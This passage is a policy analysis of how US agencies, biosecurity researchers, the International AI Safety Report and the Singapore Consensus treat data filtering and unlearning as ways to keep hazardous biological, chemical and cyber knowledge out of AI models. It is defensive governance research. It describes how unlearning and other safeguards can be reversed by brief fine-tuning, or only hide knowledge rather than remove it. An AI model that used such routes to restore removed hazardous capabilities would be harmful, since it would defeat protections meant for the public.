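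The committee suggested "more stringent data filtering" to stop saboteurs from corrupting a model with false data. Like the G7's measures against bias, this filtering is unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

The committee wanted federal agencies to treat biological databases as strategic assets and fund more public datasets that AI models can use, rather than restrict data. To address the risks, it proposed an "if-then" strategy in which the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would watch for certain kinds of data to become available, then test whether models had gained the corresponding ability. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, evaluators would check whether models could predict or design virulence.

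This is a serious objection to filtering biological sequences, but it doesn't apply well to language models. The committee excluded general-purpose chatbots such as Claude and Gemini from its study. A filter for a chatbot's training data works on documents, and a biologist can read a document and see that it explains how to grow a pathogen. That is probably easier than tracing a prediction about virulence back to particular proteins. Many research papers are still dual-use, but the difficulty is more in deciding which ones to remove than in knowing what effect the data has.

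The if-then strategy is also in some tension with the claim that risky data is hard to define. Evaluators need a list of datasets that deserve attention to use the strategy, and the committee started one.

### Sorting biological data by risk

Other researchers have tried to complete such a list and attach restrictions to it. More than 100 of them endorsed data controls after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for these controls. A companion proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels and a form of access for each.

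| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Users prove their identity |
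| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with these traits enhanced beyond those found in nature | Screening in advance |

Their evidence comes from models whose developers had already left viral data out of training. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Some of the researchers who proposed the levels then fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, which made it better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

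Leaving data out of training limits a biological model, but someone who has the data can restore at least some of the missing ability. This is the main reason to control data at the source instead of relying on each developer to filter it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the open release of models would be less worrying if hostile users could not get the data for fine-tuning. Source control would then support filtering by making it harder to restore knowledge that was kept out of the original model.

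The National Academies and Bloomfield and colleagues both single out data that links viral sequences to virulence or transmission. The National Academies would leave such data open and monitor the models, while Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict the data but let approved scientists train on it. Such access partly answers the committee's worry about vaccines, since a vaccine laboratory could apply for it. It does not answer the complaint about delay, because the mpox researchers were also legitimate users and still waited weeks.

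Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear classification rules for all scientists, including those without federal funding. To limit delays, scientists would classify their data before collecting it, with guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. The board would lift restrictions on a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. For data at the higher levels, scientists would bring their code to a secure computing facility and take away only checked results. They could not export the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, particularly with enough computing power for AI training, and that it would work in the long run only if other countries adopted similar rules.

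They also acknowledge a scientific weakness in their levels, which assume that dangerous abilities depend mostly on data about what viral genes do, not on the sequences alone. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and if larger models generalise well enough from them, the levels would need revision. A more immediate problem is that the proposal covers only newly created data. Sequences already in public archives would stay there, and as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, third parties can fine-tune models on whatever is still online. Control at the source has therefore largely come too late for existing pathogens. It is more useful for data from future experiments, especially those that measure which mutations make a virus spread.

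Access controls could instead apply to the finished models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the *Science* proposal with a January 2026 framework from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI would restrict access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. This resembles the earlier suggestion by Li and colleagues to reserve a full model for approved users, and neither approach can control access to a model once anyone publishes its weights.

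There is also pressure to make biological data more available. CNAS's *America’s Key to Biotechnology Leadership?* (2026) presents biological data prepared for AI as essential to American leadership in biotechnology. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that US biological data sits in separate stores that don't work together, and proposes managed access to fix this. This suggests that managed access need not mean less data for scientists. A government could use the same system to share data and to check who receives it.

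Developers of biological models currently decide for themselves what data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on both data-level papers, told Axios in February 2026 that there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". Some leading developers were therefore voluntarily excluding viral data as their best guess.

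## What did US agencies recommend, and what is left of it in 2026?

US agencies named data filtering and unlearning as ways to reduce misuse, but only as examples in a draft guide that seems never to have become final. The guide came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Executive Order 14110 had told NIST to write guidelines for AI developers, so its staff had to turn the order's list of dangerous capabilities into steps developers could take. The federal policies issued since the order was rescinded in January 2025 focus on testing models and deciding who may use them, and include neither filtering nor unlearning.

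### The finished guide asks developers to assess their data

NIST published two relevant texts in July 2024. The finished one, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is better known as the Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1. It applies a broader framework from 2023 to generative AI. It describes twelve risks, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and lists just over 200 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses.

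Two of the actions concern hazardous knowledge in data. The first is to "establish policies for collection, retention, and minimum quality of data", taking account of risks including "disclosure of inappropriate CBRN information". A company could meet this with a policy of excluding such material, or of keeping it and relying on refusals. The second, in the profile's part on measuring safety, is to assess whether training data contains CBRN information and how much. It also covers bias, copyright infringement, private data, obscenity and violence.

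Neither action covers what a developer should do with the material it finds, so the profile does not address removal. Assessing the data is still a large part of the work of filtering it, because a company that has run a classifier over its training data to measure the CBRN content needs only to choose a cut-off and delete what lies above it. The UK government had asked for both assessment and removal nine months earlier.

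In a third action, NIST suggests that organisations "document training data curation policies". NIST tagged this action for intellectual property, privacy and obscene content but not for CBRN, so it has no stated link to filtering out hazardous knowledge.

The modest request fits NIST's view of the danger. NIST noted that much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and that recent studies of biological attack planning had found "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". Those studies tested models available in 2023, so they are poor evidence about the models of 2026. The request also fits the focus of the public working group that the profile drew on, which covered governance, tracing AI-generated content, testing before release and disclosing incidents, but not changing what a model knows.

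### From a forecast to a safeguard

The other text from July 2024, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or AI 800-1, deals only with deliberate misuse. It was a first draft for public comment by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. The institute released the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. Both drafts use the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its wording on models that someone could easily modify.

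Under any policy on filtering, developers must filter before anyone can test the model, so in the second draft NIST wanted them to begin with forecasts. A developer would estimate the planned model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are similarly capable models already in use. Before training, it would write a list of threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. The developer would then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm and match the expected capabilities to mitigations, examples of which are in an appendix.

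A company whose current model already helps beginners fix failed virology experiments can reasonably expect a planned larger successor to be better at this. Under the second draft, the company would have to consider mitigations while it could still change the training data, and filtering is among those the draft lists.

The July 2024 draft served this purpose less well. NIST put the forecast after the threat profiles, and instead of a step that matched capabilities to mitigations, it asked each developer to decide what level of misuse risk was unacceptable.

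Forecasts are a weak basis for an expensive decision, however, and NIST acknowledged that dangerous capabilities are "difficult to predict". When a forecast is uncertain, it advised developers to test more often during development and to consider planning more mitigations. More testing can show halfway through a training run that the developer should have filtered the data, but that finding is useful mainly for the next model.

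NIST's way of counting risk also makes filtering harder to justify. The second draft applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", known as marginal risk, and in it NIST asks developers to consider the tools that attackers already have, including other AI models. This is sensible, because there is little point in filtering out information that anyone can find. But if attackers can already get instructions for growing a pathogen from a rival's open-weight model, a developer can conclude that filtering its own model would prevent almost nothing. Every later developer can use the same argument to leave the knowledge in its model.

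### How the wording changed between the drafts

Filtering and unlearning both appear in an appendix, under the heading "Improve the model's training".

| Measure | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | "Filter training data to exclude examples that could result in capabilities" that make misuse likelier | The same words |
| Unlearning | Implied, as "reducing its knowledge of harmful information" | "Consider employing machine unlearning approaches" |
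| Refusal training | In the same item as reducing knowledge | In an item of its own |
| Tamper resistance | Train the model so that fine-tuning is less able to remove safeguards | The same words |

The drafts give identical advice on filtering, including the same two examples of what to exclude, "biological sequence data" and known images of sexual abuse. DNA and protein sequences are convenient to filter because software can easily recognise them, but they are a strange example for a guide that is mostly about general-purpose models. A chatbot trained without a virus's genome may still have been trained on instructions for growing the virus, because scientists write laboratory methods in ordinary prose.

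The treatment of unlearning changed more. NIST's first draft listed reducing a model's knowledge alongside teaching it to refuse, as techniques that make a model less inclined to produce harmful output. A note cites a paper on testing whether unlearning works, so NIST clearly had unlearning in mind, but a developer could have followed the item by doing only refusal training. The UK government had not clearly distinguished the two methods in 2023 either. NIST's second draft, from January 2025, separated them and seems to be the first US government guidance for developers to name unlearning as a way to reduce a model's hazardous knowledge.

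The new item is not well drafted. It lists "exact unlearning, approximate unlearning, zero-shot learning (ZSL) and fast and efficient unlearning". Exact unlearning leaves a model as if it had never seen the data, which usually means retraining at least part of it. Approximate unlearning aims for a similar result with less computation. The item therefore covers both heavy retraining and light fine-tuning, the ambiguity Bogen and colleagues complained about. Zero-shot learning is a model's ability to handle a task without having seen examples of it, and is not a kind of unlearning. NIST may have meant zero-shot unlearning, which works without access to the original training data.

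"Consider employing" is also softer than "Filter", but the difference probably means little, because NIST gives both measures as examples in a table it introduced as a "non-exhaustive survey" of options that organisations "can consider". NIST calls the guidelines voluntary, and no company signs them, so they only provide information.

Some other advice in the drafts would have made it harder to claim falsely that knowledge had been removed from a model. NIST recommended that developers gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. It also recommended that capability tests draw out a model's best possible performance, including by fine-tuning it. If an unlearned model's knowledge returned after a little training, such a test would reveal it, and the developer could not honestly report the knowledge as gone.

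The drafts also advise developers to publish their "criteria for data filtering", though the second draft added "when possible". NIST went further here than the OECD, whose questionnaire for companies has no question about filtering out hazardous knowledge.

That was one of several places where the second draft was softer than the first. The first draft's list of safeguards ended with the option to "not develop the model at all" if nothing else could make it safe enough. In the second, NIST wrote of "delaying the development of the model". The revision incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article with later updates. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Neither account explains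 why unlearning gained its own item.

### Filtering for biology, and nothing for cyber

The second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which contains NIST's fullest discussion of filtering. NIST wrote that excluding content "such as viral and toxin data" from pretraining, together with refusal training, "may help reduce some risks while preserving beneficial capabilities". It then gave three limits. A model may perform well on a dangerous agent absent from its training data by generalising from related biology. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the excluded data. Scientists with legitimate uses for the model may find it less helpful.

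These are fair points, but NIST applied them to filtering and refusal training as if the two were a single approach. A thief would have to train a filtered model on the missing material, whereas a model trained to refuse still contains it. NIST also raised fine-tuning here only as a consequence of theft, but people can fine-tune a model without stealing it when the developer publishes the weights.

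The appendix doesn't mention unlearning. This is hard to explain, since the general table in the same draft recommends considering it, and Li and colleagues had developed their method with biological and chemical weapons among its main targets.

NIST did provide something that a filtering policy could use, a rough sorting of capabilities by how much legitimate use they have:

- Mixed dual-use capabilities, such as summarising scientific literature, have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse.
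- High-impact dual-use capabilities, such as helping with laboratory work or with the synthesis of an agent, have important legitimate uses and could also do serious harm.
- Predominantly harmful capabilities, such as spreading an agent or getting around the checks on DNA orders, have almost no legitimate use.

For the predominantly harmful group, NIST recommended detecting and blocking requests and severely restricting access, rather than removing the knowledge. Yet this group seems like the natural place to start with removal, because honest users would lose very little. NIST thought that basic controls on hosted models and identity checks could manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers. That may be right for a model on a company's own servers, but none of these controls still works once the weights are released.

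In a separate appendix on cyberattacks, NIST discussed refusals, monitoring user accounts, giving defenders access before everyone else, and protecting the weights from hackers, but it named neither filtering nor unlearning. This is probably because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the programmer who has to fix it. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would therefore stop it from helping the programmer too, and would be hard to do without damaging its ability to write software.

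### The open-weight report and the security memorandum

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report required by Executive Order 14110. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if the evidence justified restrictions.

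Those three steps were for the government, and none included asking developers to filter data or use unlearning. NTIA framed the question as whether to limit the release of model weights. Filtering or unlearning would have been a third option between limiting release and only monitoring, since both change what the public can download without stopping the download.

The White House came closer to giving removal some force in its October 2024 national security memorandum, though the section on AI risks mentions neither data filtering nor unlearning. The memorandum required the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance within 180 days on several subjects, including "how to develop mitigation measures to prevent malicious or improper use of models". The second draft of AI 800-1 cites this instruction as part of its mandate.

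A later clause of the memorandum covered federal agencies that build AI models substantially trained on biological or chemical data and release them to the public. Once the institute had published its biological and chemical guidance, the White House said, these agencies "shall incorporate this guidance into their agency's practices, as appropriate and feasible". That guidance lists filtering, so a government laboratory about to release a biology model would have had to consider filtering its data, or at least explain why filtering was not appropriate. The memorandum only implies data removal, and only for the government's own models, but no other US text of the period came as close to requiring it.

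In the memorandum, the White House also called for tests that would have exposed weak removal of knowledge. The Department of Energy was to test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve their performance. Testing after fine-tuning measures how easily someone can restore missing knowledge, a question Executive Order 14110 left open with its phrase "easily modified".

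The 180 days ended on 22 April 2025. By then the institute had only its second draft, which had been open for comment until 15 March (NIST, 2025). Whether a draft counts as published guidance is arguable. The memorandum was also in doubt, because it carried out a directive in the rescinded order and so fell within the new administration's review of everything done under that order.

### What agencies and companies still use

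NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1. In an update added in March 2026, Werner still calls it a draft and describes it as an active project as of August 2025. This is thin evidence from a secondary source, but it fits the absence of any later version. The end of the executive order did not by itself cancel the draft, which also rests on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. Developers can still follow the draft, but they cannot cite it as the settled view of the US government.

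NIST finished the Generative AI Profile, and companies that manage compliance still use it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), published on 27 March 2026, matches the profile's actions with controls in the framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The profile recommends that developers assess CBRN information in their data. The NIST text that mentions removing this information is still a draft.

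In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also renamed the institute that wrote the draft, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with companies. The mandate Lutnick announced does not include removal, and the center's tests of finished models come too late for filtering the training data.

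*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, also does not mention removal. The plan supports government testing of frontier models for CBRN and cyber risks. Its main biosecurity measure would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Executive Order 14110 had also sought this. The plan encourages developers to release open-weight models and calls for large new scientific datasets.

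These policies are consistent with each other if the hard part of making a biological weapon is getting the materials. In that case, the information an open-weight model can provide matters less, so long as suppliers refuse suspicious orders. But screening doesn't cover agents that people can obtain without ordering DNA, and the plan includes no other protection once a model's weights are public. Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to CBRN information, from the framework that the Generative AI Profile builds on.

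### Executive Order 14409 measures cyber capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The order applies to "covered frontier models" and gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to define that category based on cyber capabilities, using classified benchmarks.

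The tasks that the Congressional Research Service lists do not include filtering or unlearning. Using cyber capability as the test makes both even less relevant. Under Executive Order 14110, a model could count as dangerous because it helped people make biological weapons. The new category would presumably exclude a model that had hazardous biological knowledge but was poor at hacking, and filtering out that knowledge would not keep a model that was good at hacking out of the category. NIST had also not suggested either measure for cyber.

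A benchmark is unlikely to lead companies to remove knowledge of cyberattacks from their models, even though a model with less of it should score lower and might avoid the category. Companies compete on how well their models write and repair code, and the order directs agencies to use advanced AI to defend their networks. Three days later the president issued a second document that also encourages the use of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service reports that it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Some of those professionals work on defence against biological and chemical weapons and may well want a model that has kept its knowledge of them.

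The administration has acted more forcefully outside the order. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This restricted who could use the model, and it worked only because Anthropic controlled access.

The voluntary review gives officials one limited chance to ask about filtering. The Congressional Research Service warns companies that take part to expect "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". An official could then ask what a developer left out of its training data and why. The developer would be free not to answer, and because the model under review would already be finished, any answer could affect only how the developer trains its next model.

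## How has the International AI Safety Report judged filtering and unlearning?

The *International AI Safety Report* has compared how well data filtering and unlearning work, but it has never recommended either. US agencies listed both as options for developers without comparing them. The report described unlearning in its interim edition of May 2024 and has since become more doubtful about its durability. That edition's chapter on mitigation mentioned data filtering only in connection with bias, but by the end of 2025 the report judged filtering to be more durable than unlearning.

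### Who writes the report and which governments back it

Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, as the inspiration. Governments have less say over the AI report than over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. For the AI report, they nominate experts who comment on drafts, and the chair and writers decide on the content. A government's support therefore gives the report some prestige but does not mean that the government accepts its findings.

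The UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the interim edition as "supported by over 30 nations". The panel list in the web version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has members from exactly 30 countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union and the United Nations. The US nominee worked at the Commerce Department. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), has the same 30 countries and adds the OECD.

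The panel for the February 2026 edition has members from 29 countries. The United States is the only country missing from the earlier list, and it reportedly decided not to back this edition. Its absence probably changed the text little, since panel members give only technical feedback, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed drafts. It may have more effect on how people use the report, because a US agency seeking scientific support for a rule on training data would now have to cite a document that its own government chose not to support.

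### How the wording changed

The other two texts in the series are the full version of the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement published in November 2025.

| Text | Data filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 interim report | In the chapter on mitigation, data cleaning appears only under fairness | "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities" |
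| January 2025 report | Absent from the section on training safer models | "often suppress rather than fully remove such capabilities" |
| November 2025 update | "can more robustly prevent misuse of open-weight models" | Reversible by fine-tuning on "fewer than 100 examples" |
| February 2026 report | "an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities" | "challenging to do robustly" |

The 2024 report covered unlearning in a short section titled "Removing hazardous capabilities". Its examples were capabilities that help people make explosives, biological weapons or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. By the report's standard, an unlearned model would ideally stay unable to help even if someone tried to extract the knowledge, asked in a foreign language or fine-tuned the model a little. According to the report, existing methods often fell short of this and could damage knowledge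 worth keeping.

The interim report's chapter on mitigation gives a reason to filter training data but does not recommend doing so. The scientists noted that developers use very little human feedback in fine-tuning compared with the trillions of data points in pretraining, so fine-tuning might be "unable to fully remove harmful knowledge or capabilities from pre-training". The obvious alternative is to leave that knowledge out of the pretraining data, which the UK government had recommended seven months earlier. When the scientists discussed cleaning data, they mainly warned that removing toxic or private text can change which groups of people the data represents and so increase bias.

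By January 2025, the International AI Safety Report distinguished suppressing knowledge from removing it, as Bogen and colleagues do. It warned regulators that "models might appear to lack harmful capabilities when these are actually just hidden". A regulator who tested an unlearned model only as supplied could approve it, and a user could then revive the knowledge. The report also raises the same concern as Barez and colleagues about models recombining harmless knowledge.

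The scientists' wording was still not quite consistent, though. They followed the sentence on suppression with an example in which unlearning "can remove certain capabilities" useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Quoting only the example would make their opinion of the method seem much higher than it was.

### Filtering gets its own discussion

In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put data filtering first among the ways to train a safer model. They wrote that filtering shows promise and may be better at preventing complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon, than simpler behaviour, such as producing offensive text. This is probably because help with a weapon depends on a large body of specialised material, which a filter can find and exclude, whereas a model can learn to be offensive from scattered examples on almost any topic.

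The International AI Safety Report's update warns that developers cannot be sure of catching every harmful document in such large datasets. Researchers know that bigger and more varied datasets make better models, but they know much less about how particular data produces particular abilities. The update adds that filtering can conflict with commercial aims. For example, a model that writes good code is valuable to customers and potentially useful to hackers. NIST had left filtering and unlearning out of its advice on cyberattacks, probably for the same reason.

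The two methods differ most clearly in open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues reported that users can reverse unlearning with a little fine-tuning. The same is often true of a related approach that edits concepts such as "violence" out of a model's internal workings. Filtering seemed harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues still called technical protections for open-weight models "immature" overall.

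The update also defines unlearning techniques confusingly, as ones that "aim to make models resistant to harmful modification". In the earlier editions, unlearning aims to remove a capability. Some unlearning methods also try to make models resistant to modification, but according to the update they mostly fail. A drafter who borrowed this definition could write a clause on "unlearning" that required tamper resistance or assumed it.

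In 2025, three leading developers could not rule out that their new models would help someone create a biological weapon. According to the update, they responded with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Developers can add all of these after training, whereas filtering the data would have meant training the models again from the start.

### The 2026 edition in detail

The February 2026 edition has a table of 17 technical safeguards. Six of them, including data curation and unlearning, help developers build a safer model. The rest are for monitoring a model in use or tracing models and their output.

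Bengio and colleagues describe content filters in stronger terms than data curation or unlearning. They call content filters, another name for input and output classifiers, a "very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks". They say data curation "can be useful", and specifically mention its use for producing open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful fine-tuning. They call unlearning "a targeted way of removing harmful capabilities", but warn that it may not last and may affect other abilities. The same entry defines unlearning as training meant to "actively suppress" capabilities, although the scientists had separated unlearning from suppression a year earlier.

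Content filters are rated more favorably in the table and are cheaper to change than a training set. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably decide to spend its money on them, but a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on them.

The text that accompanies the table is more positive about data curation. Bengio and colleagues explain that some data contributes far more than its share to dangerous capabilities. A model trained on virology papers, for example, might be better at assisting with harmful biology. They then list what makes filtering hard:

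- It is expensive to apply to very large datasets.
- Filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data that remains.
- Text on the internet is in many languages, and decisions about what to remove can reflect cultural bias.
- Whether a document is harmful depends on its context.

The last two difficulties cause particular problems for policy. A blocklist of English technical terms would miss a laboratory protocol written in Russian, so a developer could filter carefully and still leave a good deal of harmful material in the data. And if harm depends on context, an instruction to remove "harmful data" leaves developers to make the hardest decision, which is what counts as harmful. The UK government's phrase "where appropriate" had the same effect.

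Bengio and colleagues also find that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, which refines the update's point about weapons and offensive text. If so, a developer gets the most protection by removing a lot of biology, including much that vaccine researchers would want the model to know. A narrow filter would remove less of that knowledge, but the evidence that it works is weaker.

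The scientists write that current unlearning methods "can make models substantially safer", though some good uses are lost. The update reports that a few dozen examples can undo these methods, which seems to conflict with that claim unless the two apply to different users. An unlearned model may well be less dangerous in the hands of someone who can only send prompts to a hosted version, while someone who has the weights can fine-tune it to reverse the unlearning. The scientists raise doubts about robustness mainly where they discuss using unlearning to make open-weight models tamper-resistant.

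The International AI Safety Report does not specify which safeguards developers should adopt. It states that best practices "are not yet established" and that developers' approaches vary widely. It leaves policymakers to decide whether and how to support the adoption of safeguards.

### What the 2026 edition adds on open-weight models

The International AI Safety Report devotes a separate section to the release of model weights, which is irreversible. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users can find another copy. Developers also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so any dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available for download.

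Bengio and colleagues endorse data filtering more strongly than any other technical mitigation they list. They say that removing harmful examples from the training data can work ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than safeguards added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They extend the idea to "downstream adapters", people who fine-tune someone else's model for their own purposes. Adapters can filter the data they add, but they can't remove what the original developer put in.

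The scientists also say there is a major gap in the evidence on how well any of these protections work in the real world. They note that OpenAI used some of the proposed techniques in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, but they don't specify which techniques. OpenAI reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. But the scientists also cite research in which people disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and they warn that testing how robust a safeguard is remains difficult.

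NIST's draft guidance left open the argument that a developer could decline to filter because rival models already offer the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one way to judge a release, but caution that small increases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk". Each new model may add only a little to what attackers can already do, but after ten releases the total may be large. A developer that compares its model only with the most recent rival would miss this cumulative increase.

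Filtering may also have value for closed models, because a thief who stole the weights would still have to supply whatever the developer had filtered out, as in NIST's example. The scientists don't make this connection, though they discuss theft in a box in the same section. By December 2025 they had found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

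### The Singapore Consensus goes further on filtering

Singapore has twice brought scientists together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorted the field into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them in use. The second, in May 2026, led to a new edition dated July 2026 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It synthesises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of leading American and Chinese developers.

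The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* could not draw on *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared later, in August 2025. In the new edition, Bengio and colleagues treat the evidence on filtering as a development of the past year. They write that work on pretraining data "can build strong safeguards into AI systems", and they call data curation "a state-of-the-art method for making models more benign under modifications" for open-weight models. Their summary for policymakers is more favourable than any edition of the report, describing data curation as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

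However, a "state of the art" method may still be poor. The Singapore paper lists three things that researchers do not yet understand: which capabilities curation works for, how to do it well at scale, and how the contents of the training data relate to the abilities that emerge. The third gap resembles the National Academies' objection to filtering biological data.

The International AI Safety Report is more pessimistic about unlearning than about filtering. It says that attempts at tamper-resistant methods "have broadly struggled", and that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. This figure is not directly comparable with the update's "fewer than 100 examples", because a step is one adjustment of the model's weights, usually made after a batch of examples, and training can reuse the same examples many times. By either measure, the methods would do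 little to stop a determined user. The summary for policymakers lists careful filtering as an existing safeguard and reliable unlearning as something researchers still have to develop.

The authors also make a new proposal, that developers share their filters. They argue that filters for material such as bioweapon protocols are easy to share, and that "no developer benefits from this content in their corpus". Sharing would spread the cost of building filters and weaken the excuse for not filtering because a rival has left the knowledge in. The claim that no developer benefits is convincing for weapons protocols, but less convincing for the dual-use research around them, which a company selling to drug developers would want to keep. Competitors might therefore agree on a short list of material to filter and argue about the rest.

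Cyberattacks are again a difficult case for filtering. The International AI Safety Report's technical section calls data curation effective for limiting knowledge of both cyber and biological attacks. Its summary for policymakers includes filtering among the priorities for biological and chemical security, but not among those for cyber misuse, where it favours harder tests, faster repairs and tools that help defenders. The report doesn't explain the omission, but the most likely reason is the commercial value of coding, which the update mentions.

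The Singapore paper is also more precise about the tenfold figure, attributing it to O'Brien and colleagues and specifying that it concerns text about biological hazards and how well the filtered model resisted learning those capabilities through fine-tuning. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* presents the same figure as a general statement about harmful examples and harmful fine-tuning. A result from one domain does not establish a rule for chemistry or cyberattacks, which have different literatures and overlap with legitimate work to different degrees.

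The agreement between these three texts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, belonged to the writing group for every edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and its November update, and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text. The Singapore text's list of research proposals also draws on the report. This overlap is not improper, because few people specialise in the subject and many others reviewed the drafts.

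### Why it matters that nobody recommends anything

On the scales for wording and force, every edition of the *International AI Safety Report* rates as an informational document that describes filtering or unlearning. The Singapore Consensus differs slightly because it recommends research. It states that it is "not a policy document", and a developer that ignored filtering entirely would not be going against it.

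The UK government recommended filtering in October 2023, and NIST included it in its drafts of July 2024 and January 2025. At that time, the International AI Safety Report's sections on safer training did not discuss filtering as a way to limit hazardous knowledge. Better evidence appeared later in documents that give no instructions, while NIST's draft has apparently not changed.

The scientists had good reasons not to recommend filtering. China, the European Union and, until 2026, the United States could all support a description of the evidence. A recommendation to filter would have raised the question of who bears the cost, and some governments might have withdrawn. It would also have required deciding how much useful biology a society should give up for a given reduction in the risk of an attack, which science cannot determine.

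Supporters and opponents of filtering can therefore both cite the same pages accurately. A regulator can point to the finding that filtering is effective and outlasts defences added after training, while a developer that would rather not filter can point to the costs, the errors and the lack of established best practice.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is otherwise descriptive, but it makes a recommendation in one sentence about open-weight models. To avoid catastrophic harm, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", including the risk that someone will fine-tune the model to remove its protections. This advice is sensible, but it concerns finished models, which developers would have to retrain to apply data filtering.

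## What does the EU Code of Practice require of developers?

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced AI models to use safeguards that can withstand attack, but lets them choose which ones. Its list of examples starts with data filtering and doesn't include unlearning. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can therefore follow the Code without removing any hazardous knowledge. That is much harder for a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, because few other safeguards would still work after release.

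### From the AI Act to the Code

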